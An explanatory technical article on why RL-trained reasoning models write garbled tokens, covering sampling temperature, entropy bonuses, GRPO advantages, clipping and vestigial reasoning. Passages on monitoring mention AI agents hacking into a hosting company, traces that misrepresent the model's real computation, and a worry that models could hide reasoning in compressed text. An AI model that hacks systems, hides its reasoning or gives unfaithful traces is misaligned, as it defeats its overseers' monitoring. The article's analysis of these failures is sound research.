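# Sampling temperature, entropy control and garbled tokens in the reasoning of RL-trained language models

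## Temperature, entropy and rewards that check only the answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some models trained this way write traces containing garbled tokens, which are stray foreign words, scraps of computer code or symbols that make no sense in context.

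A small model, trained by a team in the SPAR research programme for *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, was given a problem about Carrie, who wants an iPhone that costs 800 dollars. She can trade in her Samsung for 240 dollars and earns 80 dollars a week babysitting, and the model had to work out how many weeks she must work. Its reasoning starts sensibly but becomes garbled in the middle of a sentence. After "she can trade in her Samsung" come "DataURL", a Korean syllable, "MethodInfo", the Thai word for elephant, "-sidebar.ColumnStyles" and other fragments, followed by an arrow and the right figure, 240 dollars. The word "babysitting" also breaks off after five letters into a similar run of tokens. The model still correctly subtracts to get 560 dollars and divides to get the right answer, 7 weeks.

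The team had raised the sampling temperature and added an entropy bonus, so the garbled tokens may just be noise that the training procedure introduced and the reward failed to remove. If so, training with ordinary settings should keep the reasoning readable. Otherwise, or if noise explains only some of the garbling, readable reasoning also depends on something else in training.

### Drawing one token at a time

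A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or symbols. Its vocabulary holds 100,000 or more tokens from many scripts and programming languages. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice among hundreds of thousands of tokens, repeated over several thousand steps. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token. A formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

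Each sampled token is added to the end of the text, and the model uses the lengthened text as input when sampling the next token. All the randomness comes from sampling, since appending a token is deterministic, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. A stray token therefore stays in the text and is part of the input for every later token.

The sampling temperature, T, is a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities:

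p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and so sharpens the distribution. A temperature above 1 flattens it. How flat the distribution is can be put into one number, its entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally probable, at about 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

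Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary had only three tokens, and that after "she has to work 7" the model gave "weeks" a score of 4, "full" a score of 2 and "DataURL" a score of 0. (The scores are invented.)

| Temperature | "weeks" | "full" | "DataURL" | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.12% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 75.0% | 19.8% | 5.2% | 0.69 |

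The tokens rank in the same order at every temperature, with "weeks" always the most likely. But raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 lowers the probability of "weeks" by only about a fifth, while the probability of "DataURL" grows more than fortyfold. A tail token is one with very low probability in its context. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them at every step, each far less likely than the one in the table. Many are sensible words that are unusual in that context, so a tail token is not necessarily garbled.

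Temperature is a setting that can be changed without changing the model, whereas entropy is a measurement that training changes by changing the model's scores. Training can also counteract the temperature setting. Only the ratio z/T enters the formula, so a model trained at T = 1.5 could cancel the flattening completely by making every gap between its scores 1.5 times as large.

### One step of training

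Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks where a program can check the result. Yang and colleagues describe Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as one of the two algorithms that dominate current practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One GRPO step works as follows.

The model first writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same question. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, sampling 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1, with 32 questions in each training step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

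A program then checks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags, but deliberately did not constrain what it wrote between them.

Next comes the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a rollout scored than its group:

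A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one of −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learn from; *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the signal already fades when most rollouts in a group score the same.

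Finally, the update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so in a trace like Carrie's, "DataURL" gets the same advantage (+1.73, for example) as "560". All correct rollouts in a group also share one advantage, so a tidier solution gets no more than any other correct one. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) observes, the objective therefore does not depend on how probability is spread among the correct rollouts.

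Three other parts of the objective affect how far the probabilities can move. The first is the clipping range, which limits how much a single step can change a token's probability. The algorithm divides the token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Once that ratio passes 1 + ε (for a positive advantage) or falls below 1 − ε (for a negative one), moving further in the same direction no longer improves the objective in that step. If ε is 0.2, for instance, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops once the probability reaches 1.2 times its original value.

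The KL penalty penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy from before training. It is the only part of this standard objective that can penalize a token for being unlikely under the reference model, although it doesn't measure whether the token makes sense. Its weight can be very small. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero. In the R1-Zero run, it also replaced the reference with the newest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement.

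An optional entropy bonus rewards the model for staying unpredictable. It adds the average entropy of the next-token distributions to the objective, multiplied by a weight called the entropy coefficient. Yang and colleagues say this weight is hard to set because the bonus fails to keep entropy up if the weight is too small and introduces excessive randomness if it is too large.

### Garbled tokens, language switching and shorthand

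Many traces look strange without being garbled. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero suffered from "poor readability, and language mixing", and at least the language mixing is not noise.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied models that mix English and Chinese in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. In one example, an English sentence about the ratio of similar triangles has the word "similar" in Chinese, which a bilingual reader can easily follow. Some Chinese traces include an English technical term, or the word "undefined", which is one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. Others switch to English entirely when the model gets stuck. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to mathematics problems posed in Chinese, against 0.6% for the same problems in English. Li and colleagues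 report using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so random sampling during generation cannot have caused those switches, though randomness during training might have helped teach them.

Switching languages also seems to help the model on some problems. When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens to keep the model in Chinese, accuracy on the MATH500 problem set fell by 5.6 percentage points, though some of that loss may come from the blocking itself, which forces the model away from its usual way of reasoning. The same constraint improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, so switching does not always help. In another model, Li and colleagues found that switching increased over successive stages of RLVR, and that mixed-language rollouts scored better than monolingual ones in the same group. An outcome reward would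 then strengthen switching because it is associated with correct answers, even without tail noise.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined a wider sample of 7,000 traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. When the models switched languages, they often quoted the prompt in its original language or translated it into one with more text in their training data. The paper rates the coherence of a switch by its fluency (whether it reads naturally) and its accuracy (whether the words are the right ones). The two ratings can differ, as in traces responding to Burmese prompts, which scored high on fluency and lower on accuracy. A wrong foreign word in a smooth sentence is a borderline case between switching and garble, and no definition will classify every instance.

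Shorthand is a separate case, because a terse trace leaves out articles, steps or explanations, but every token that remains may be needed. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial traces from 12 models to weaker models and recorded whether the weaker models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy of the 12 and the least repetition, but ranked eleventh in how much its traces helped. The likely cause is missing steps, which a lower temperature would not obviously restore.

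These distinctions matter for measuring readability. In the study that includes Carrie's trace, another language model scored traces from 0 to 100, using a prompt that called for English text, standard word choice and a length "neither too terse nor too verbose". A fluent Chinese trace, a telegraphic one and one littered with code could all lose points, and readers could not tell from the score alone which problem a trace had.

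### Why anyone needs the text to be readable

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text of a trace, and even this has no settled measure. Roytburg and colleagues list earlier work that took it to mean whether a human can follow the reasoning, whether an automated judge finds meaningless text in it, or whether a weak checker can use it to catch a bad answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes a workable scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model, calibrated against human ratings, grades each trace on whether a person with the user's own language abilities could follow it without outside help.

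Davies and Bearman want the number because people and other models read traces to catch misbehaviour. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the activity had it been running. Such a system needs text it can interpret. A later OpenAI report on misaligned agents included plain-language "translations" beside excerpts from the agents' traces. Davies and Bearman remark that this was presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

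Monitoring depends on more than legibility, however. A legible trace can misrepresent the computation that produced the answer, for instance when the model settles on an answer and then supplies a plausible justification. This is a failure of faithfulness, which requires other tests. Conversely, a patient reader can pick out every step of the arithmetic among the garbled tokens in Carrie's trace. Google DeepMind, in a report that Davies and Bearman quote, called its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones while describing its traces as still legible. A finding about garbled tokens is therefore evidence about legibility but, on its own, rather weak evidence about whether monitoring works.

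### Too little randomness and too much

Entropy can fall too low or rise too high during training. Jiang and colleagues describe entropy collapse, in which the model becomes nearly deterministic early on and its rollouts become close copies of one another. These copies earn the same reward, so their advantages vanish and learning stalls. In entropy explosion, probability spreads almost evenly over the vocabulary and the output becomes meaningless tokens. A bonus meant to prevent collapse can cause an explosion if its weight is too high. The model needs varied rollouts to learn, so a developer who wants readable traces can't simply push entropy as low as possible.

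There are four kinds of evidence on how these failures affect traces. Theoretical work derives the objective's effect on an improbable token from assumptions about how the model learns. Controlled experiments change only the temperature or the bonus, so they are the best guide to causes, but most use small models and short runs. Developers' training reports give the settings of large runs, in which several things usually changed at once. Observations of released models show garble in systems people use, where it matters most, but outside observers seldom know the training temperature.

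## How a garbled token enters a trace and what the reward does to it

We can predict from theory how often a sampler will draw a token like the "DataURL" in Carrie's trace, and how training will then change that token's probability. Predicting the frequency takes only arithmetic, while predicting the effect of training takes one derivative and an assumption about whether the token affects the answer. The result for training depends heavily on that assumption.

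### What temperature does to a long tail

Take a toy case in which, at T = 1, one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 tail tokens share the other 0.001 equally. Each tail token then has one chance in a hundred million. Dividing the scores by T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T, so the share of the whole tail is

tail share = N q^(1/T) / (1 + N q^(1/T))

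N is the number of tail tokens, and q is one tail token's probability divided by the sensible token's at T = 1, about 0.00000001.

| Temperature | Tail's share of each draw | Tail tokens per 1,000 drawn | 1,000-token traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.000000005 | 0.000005 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1.3 | 6.6% | 66 | practically all |
| 1.5 | 32% | 317 | practically all |

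The chance of drawing no tail token in 1,000 tokens is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of drawing at least one. Reasoning traces are often much longer. At T = 1, a 10,000-token trace would contain ten tail tokens on average, and only about one such trace in 22,000 would contain none.

Even at T = 1.5, each tail token has a probability of only about three in a million. The noise arises because there are so many of them, so the sampler mostly draws a different one each time. Carrie's trace fits this pattern, with a Korean syllable, a Thai word and unrelated scraps of code. A nonsense word that kept recurring would need another explanation.

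Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, removes much of this noise. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the sensible token exceeds the threshold alone, so the whole tail is discarded. Top-p removes less noise at high temperature if the sampler applies the temperature before truncating. At T = 1.5 the sensible token has only 68% of the probability, so the sampler must keep most of the tail to reach 95%, and 28% of draws are still noise. Min-p truncation discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. It would remove this tail at all four temperatures, because each tail token stays at least 200,000 times less likely than the sensible one.

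Training runs often sample without truncation. The documented defaults of verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, are a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and no limit on the number of candidate tokens, so the sampler can draw any token in the vocabulary. Lou, Xu and colleagues (*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, 2026) point out that nucleus sampling is standard when people use a model, but GRPO-style training samples rollouts from the full vocabulary, including low-probability tokens.

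The toy case's flat tail exaggerates how much of the leftover probability goes to nonsense, since in a real model much of it goes to plausible alternatives, such as a synonym or a comma. A real model's confidence also varies from one position to the next. Lou and colleagues argue that low probability alone doesn't make a token an error, since an improbable token may be a useful experiment where the model is uncertain how to continue. A token with the same probability is much more likely to be an error where the model strongly favored another token. But the toy case may underestimate how often stray tokens occur, because it treats every draw as independent. A real stray token becomes part of the input, and a model may be less certain how to continue text that already contains garble.

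### One advantage for the whole rollout

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for Carrie's problem and only the garbled one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Every token in the correct rollout, including the garbled ones, therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, while every token in the other seven gets −0.38, including those in clear sentences. If all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces nor removes the garble.

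verl's code does the same calculation but uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, so it would give +2.47 and −0.35 for this group.

### Why rare tokens get large updates

Although all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, it does not move them all equally. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary:

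log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO moves the model along the gradient of this quantity for each sampled token k, multiplied by the advantage A. Differentiating gives, at T = 1,

push on z_k ∝ A (1 − p_k)

push on z_j ∝ −A p_j, for every other token j

In the toy case, with an advantage of +2.65, a sampled sensible token gets an upward push of 2.65 × 0.001, or 0.00265. A sampled tail token gets almost the full 2.65, about a thousand times as much. Nearly all of the corresponding downward push then falls on the sensible token, which holds nearly all of the remaining probability. In a rewarded trace with 999 sensible tokens and one stray, the stray gets about as much upward push as the other 999 combined.

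Even a large increase in a token's score adds little to its probability when that probability is tiny. With an invented learning rate, one appearance in the correct rollout might raise the stray token's score by 0.27 and lower the sensible token's by the same amount. The stray token's probability would then rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1.7 in 100 million. Training can reinforce the token further only if it is sampled again. With 512 rollouts per step, as in the R1-Zero run, and 1,000 tokens in each, any given tail token in the toy case would appear about once in 200 steps at T = 1. At T = 1.5 it would appear once or twice per step. High temperature therefore adds noise to individual traces and also gives training many more chances to act on the same stray token.

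The same parameters also produce every other token, so an update on a rare token affects the rest of the distribution. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on logic puzzles. They sorted the sampled tokens into four bands by probability and found that gradient size was roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When they updated the model on only the tokens below 0.25, probabilities in all four bands changed much as they did in a full update. Updating on only the tokens above 0.75 gave a quite different pattern, and even those tokens' own probabilities changed less than when the model was updated on only the tokens below 0.25. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more likely,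 although the objective favours raising the probability of all of them.

Yang, Luo and colleagues also prove that the gradient at every layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p. The proof assumes that no layer stretches or shrinks a signal beyond fixed limits. Those limits multiply from layer to layer, so the two bounds can be far apart in a deep network. The measured gradients are therefore better evidence that the rule holds in practice.

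Their simplest remedy, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.3, a token with a probability near zero keeps about 70% of its advantage, which is a mild correction to a thousandfold difference. A second method, Low-Probability Token Isolation, updates the model first on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5 and then on the others, so that the second update can correct damage from the first. On the logic puzzles, starting from a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods improved on ordinary GRPO by 35.9% and 38.5% respectively, and by 46.2% together.

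These gains are in accuracy, not legibility. The experiment supports the claim that rare tokens dominate updates, but it does not isolate the garbled ones, because a token with a probability of 0.2 is usually an ordinary word.

### Whether the reward ever penalizes nonsense

It is tempting to conclude that outcome rewards never penalize nonsense, since the checking program looks only at the answer. But training penalizes anything that makes a correct answer less likely. If s is the success rate of the whole group and s_g is the success rate of the rollouts that contain a certain garbled token, the average advantage of that token is approximately

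(s_g − s) / std(r)

If half of all rollouts succeed, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5. A token that derails the reasoning, so that only 30% of the rollouts containing it succeed, then has an average advantage of −0.4. Because the factor 1 − p is close to 1 for a rare token, a failed rollout pushes the token's probability down strongly. Lou and colleagues call the reinforcement of bad tokens in successful rollouts "positive-credit contamination", but they accept that failed rollouts can penalize such tokens.

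This penalty depends on some rollouts scoring higher than others, so very heavy garbling can remove it. At T = 1.5 in the toy case, every trace contains hundreds of stray tokens. If all eight rollouts fail as a result, every advantage is zero and the stray tokens receive no penalty.

A stray token that has no effect on the answer has an average advantage of zero. In the group with one success, it appears in the correct rollout one time in eight, with an advantage of +2.65, and in a wrong one seven times in eight, with an advantage of −0.38, so the two cancel on average. Each update is still large, so the token's probability drifts at random, and a few chance appearances in correct rollouts can raise it.

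Reward effects that average to zero can still do harm. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, regardless of what the model wrote. This raised entropy and made the models worse on a broad set of prompts, but on a narrow set, such as 100 mathematics problems, it could strengthen answers that were already likely and even improve performance. These rewards carried no information about any token, whereas the reward in ordinary RLVR still favours the tokens that matter to the answer, which should limit random drift more.

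The KL penalty provides a steadier force. In the version of the objective that Yang, Luo and colleagues analyse, the penalty adds this term to the advantage:

β (p_ref / p − 1)

where β is the weight of the penalty and p_ref is the token's probability under the reference model. For a garbled token that has become much more likely than it was in the reference model, the term approaches −β. This is enough to pull a harmless stray token back, because the reward does not push it either way on average. But the pull never exceeds β, however common the token becomes. With the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, an average advantage of just over +0.04 would overcome it. If half of all rollouts succeed, that means a success rate of 52% among those containing the token. With R1-Zero's weight of 0.001, 50.05% would do.

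A garbled token needs only a slight association with success to spread, and it doesn't have to cause the success. If a model tends to produce garbled tokens only in its longer traces, and longer traces solve more problems, then garbled tokens would appear more often in successful rollouts. Training would reinforce them along with the reasoning that solved the problems.

### Vestigial reasoning

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph argues that much of what reasoning models write is left over from training, which reinforces patterns that accompanied high rewards whether or not they helped. Evolution can similarly leave an animal with an organ it no longer uses. If a useless pattern doesn't lower the reward, training doesn't push the model to drop it.

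Biddulph's main example is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. Training rewarded decisions that matched a simple rule the model had to discover, such as approving only Canadians. The trained model followed the rule while writing irrelevant reasoning. At Biddulph's request, Arditi forced the model to answer immediately. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original instructions, and to 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

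Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. If the rule approved about half of the applicants, guessing would score 50%, so the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may have caused some of that loss, but the reasoning may also have helped the model decide correctly, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

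Another result from the same loan experiments is better evidence that training acts on correlation. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and recorded how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute, such as income, in its reasoning. Mentions tended to become more frequent if they had correlated with correct answers before training, and rarer if the correlation had been negative.

One reader objected that a length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer traces, would probably get rid of useless tokens. Biddulph largely agreed, but he worries that it would encourage models to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. The objection also means that his account applies best to models trained with little or no length penalty.

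His examples are fluent text. Arun Jose extends the idea to garble in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), suggesting that illegible tokens may be "vestigially useful", meaning that they contain no reasoning but prompt the model to continue reasoning. Biddulph replied that he had meant tokens that are of no use to the trained model. Removing them might still hurt its performance, but only because it was trained with them present.

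He proposed a test that could separate these possibilities. A researcher would delete the illegible tokens from a model's traces, or replace them with dots, and then fine-tune the model on the cleaned traces with the original answers. If the model was about as accurate as before, the garbled tokens had carried no information the model needed. Another commenter gave a 90% chance that accuracy would fall by no more than three percentage points in a similar experiment. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose traces are very hard to read, and said he had wanted to run a version of the experiment but had not done so.

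Garbled tokens may also become useful to the model as training continues. The team that trained the model behind Carrie's trace saw no sign that the nonsense tokens served a function, but said in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* that a longer run might teach the model to use them. A commenter expected this to happen, because occasionally using tokens that are already there should earn slightly more reward than ignoring them.

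### When the loss also divides by the temperature

The temperature T affects sampling, and it can also affect the update. Training code calculates the probability of each sampled token for the update, with or without dividing the scores by T.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that if the code leaves T out, rollouts sampled at any temperature other than 1 come from a different distribution than the one used in the loss, which is based on the model's unscaled scores. If training only imitated successful rollouts, this mismatch would teach the toy model to produce noise. At T = 1.5, about a third of the tokens it imitated could come from the tail, and its tail share at T = 1 would rise from 0.1% towards that level. GRPO also lowers the probability of tokens in failed rollouts, which cancels this effect as long as the noise is unrelated to success.

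Common libraries put T in. In a published copy of verl's *dp actor*, the file that carries out the model's updates, the code divides the scores by the temperature both when it records the probabilities of the rollouts and when it computes the update. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, from the company's own training library, does the same, under a comment that reads "Divide logits by sampling temperature" (logits are the raw scores). The push on a sampled token's score becomes

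A (1 − p_k(T)) / T

where p_k(T) is the token's probability after flattening. The model that training improves is then the flattened, high-temperature one, and it can improve by sharpening its scores.

Suppose stray tokens do lead the toy model to fewer correct answers at T = 1.5. Training can bring the tail share at that temperature back from 32% to 0.1% by making every gap between the model's scores 1.5 times as large. At T = 1, the trained model's tail share would then be about one in ten million, ten thousand times smaller than before training. Only about one 1,000-token trace in 10,000 would contain a tail token. Training at high temperature could therefore produce a model that writes cleaner text at T = 1 than the original did.

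Whether the model compensates for the noise depends on how much the stray tokens harm its answers. If they do no harm, the reward does not push the model to sharpen its scores against them. A short run may also end before the model has fully compensated. The result of an experiment at T = 1.5 therefore depends on both the training and the temperature at which the researchers later generate the traces they grade.

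Some published measurements fit sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by RLVR. Above T = 1, the original model produced more random and less coherent tokens and its accuracy fell, while the trained version stayed fairly stable. On a set of competition problems, the trained version had an entropy of 0.22 at T = 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 brought this to 0.47, about the level of the original at 0.6. But the researchers did not vary the training temperature, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained model's lower entropy compensates for noisy sampling or has some other cause.

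Dividing by T also changes the entropy reported in training logs. verl and Hugging Face both compute entropy from the divided scores, and verl applies its entropy bonus to that value. With the same original scores, the toy model has an entropy of 0.02 nats at T = 1 and 4.3 nats at T = 1.5. A run at high temperature can therefore log high entropy even when the model is nearly deterministic at T = 1.

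## Why training drains entropy, and where an entropy bonus puts it back

On its own, RLVR usually makes a model more certain of every token it writes. This should reduce stray tokens, since a sampler rarely picks an unlikely token when nearly all the probability is on one. But it also leads to entropy collapse, which stalls learning, so developers add controls to keep entropy up. Some of these can also make nonsense more likely.

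### Why reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the effect of one update on entropy, adapting an earlier result by Jiacai Liu. The derivation starts from a single token. If training raises the score of token k by a small amount Δz_k, the entropy at that position changes by about

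−p_k (log p_k + H) Δz_k

The average log-probability at the position is −H, where H is the entropy. Raising a token's score lowers entropy if its log-probability is above this average and increases entropy if it is below.

Suppose "weeks" has a probability of 90% and "full" has 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. Raising the score of "weeks" by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02 nats, while raising the score of "full" by 0.1 increases it by about 0.02.

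Adding up the changes for the whole vocabulary gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to gain more than unlikely ones. To find Δz, Cui and colleagues consider two idealized training algorithms. In the ordinary policy gradient, a token's score changes in proportion to p_k A_k, where A_k is its average advantage at that position. In the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities instead of scores, it changes in proportion to A_k alone. With a learning rate η, the natural version gives

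ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

So entropy falls when the tokens that the model is already likely to choose also lead to more correct answers, as they usually do in a competent model. Cui and colleagues tested the relationship on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was large at first, when entropy was falling fast, and later settled at a lower level. It was larger for easy problems than for hard ones. The test treated each complete response as one action, so it supports the formula for responses more directly than for individual tokens.

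The formula also shows why an entropy log is a poor detector of garbled tokens. In the toy case with 100,000 tail tokens, raising one tail token's score by 0.27 adds only about 0.00000005 nats of entropy. A particular nonsense word could become thousands of times more likely at one position and barely change the average entropy over a long trace. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense either, because a model can assign nearly all the probability to a nonsense token.

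### Accuracy bought with entropy

Cui and colleagues observed the same pattern in 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 updates used up 73% of the entropy on average and produced 76% of the improvement in performance. By update 800, both figures were above 90%.

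Accuracy on held-out problems, R, followed a simple curve:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. They hardly changed across three training algorithms, and they varied smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

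If the curve holds down to zero entropy, accuracy stops there at b − a. The remaining gain at entropy H is a(e^H − 1). For a model that starts at 0.5 nats, this is 0.65a at the beginning and 0.02a once entropy has fallen to 0.02 nats, so about 97% of the possible improvement has already happened by then. More computing power would then improve accuracy very little unless something restored the entropy.

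The curve describes training without intervention, and it doesn't prove that a model must lose entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with training data that the model hadn't freshly generated itself. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus whose weight increased whenever entropy was below its starting value of 0.37 nats and decreased whenever entropy was above it. After an initial dip, entropy fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus.

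A model can perform well even with near-zero entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems. Ranking the methods by accuracy did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy.

### How the clipping range tilts the balance

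Correct answers are not the only thing that lowers entropy. The clipping range contributes as well, because its two limits mostly affect unlikely tokens.

The upper clipping limit holds back rare tokens while likely ones keep growing. With the usual setting of 0.2, an update stops pushing up a token in a successful rollout once its probability has risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. A token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the limit, so the limit never affects it.

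DAPO, a 2025 training method, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. This change, called clip-higher, lets the token at 0.1% reach 0.128% in one step. The difference compounds, so a token that hit its limit at every step would need 56 steps to grow a millionfold instead of 76. In practice a tail token rarely appears often enough to grow like this, and the limit doesn't reverse an update that has already overshot it. The higher limit applies equally to a useful unusual word and to a fragment of code, provided that both appear in successful rollouts.

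The lower limit stops a token in a failed rollout from losing more than about 20% of its probability in one step. This protects rare tokens from being eliminated, including garbled tokens that contributed to the failure.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified setting that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, compared with an update without clipping. They do this by splitting the change in entropy into a part due to the reward and a part due to each limit. The proof assumes that every score can move independently, considers a single small step, and requires one token to hold nearly all the probability, which is about 98.6% for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a small learning rate.

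Many positions come close to this condition. Park and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The effects disappear when the model starts from random weights, which spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.

To check the result in a real network, Park and colleagues made four copies of a partly trained model and gave each the same update with a different combination of limits. The upper limit alone lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit alone raised it by about 0.0005. With both limits at 0.2, the upper one has the greater effect, so entropy fell even when they replaced the real rewards with random ones. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards raised entropy on a broad set of prompts, but Park and colleagues attribute the fall they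 saw to clipping, so runs that clip differently may give different results.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several settings for the two limits:

| Setting | Upper limit | Lower limit | Final entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Clip-higher | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.539 |
| Looser lower limit | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
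| No clipping | none | none | 0.067 |

All five results fit the theory, although entropy still collapsed without clipping. Clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per batch of rollouts, because the model's probabilities haven't changed since the rollouts were sampled. In a run like this, entropy fell to 0.118 nats, about a third of its starting value. So clipping speeds up the fall, but the reward causes much of it.

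### Successful and failed rollouts

Researchers disagree about which rollouts cause the drop in entropy. Jin and colleagues attribute it to tokens with positive advantage, those in successful rollouts. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 nats, more than twice its starting value, when they used only those with zero or negative advantage.

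They explain that the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding a rollout makes those tokens even more likely, and penalizing one makes them less likely. This explanation is incomplete because each update to a likely token is also much smaller than an update to an unlikely one. If every token at a position had the same advantage, the many small updates and the few large ones would cancel on average. The two training runs are therefore stronger evidence than this explanation.

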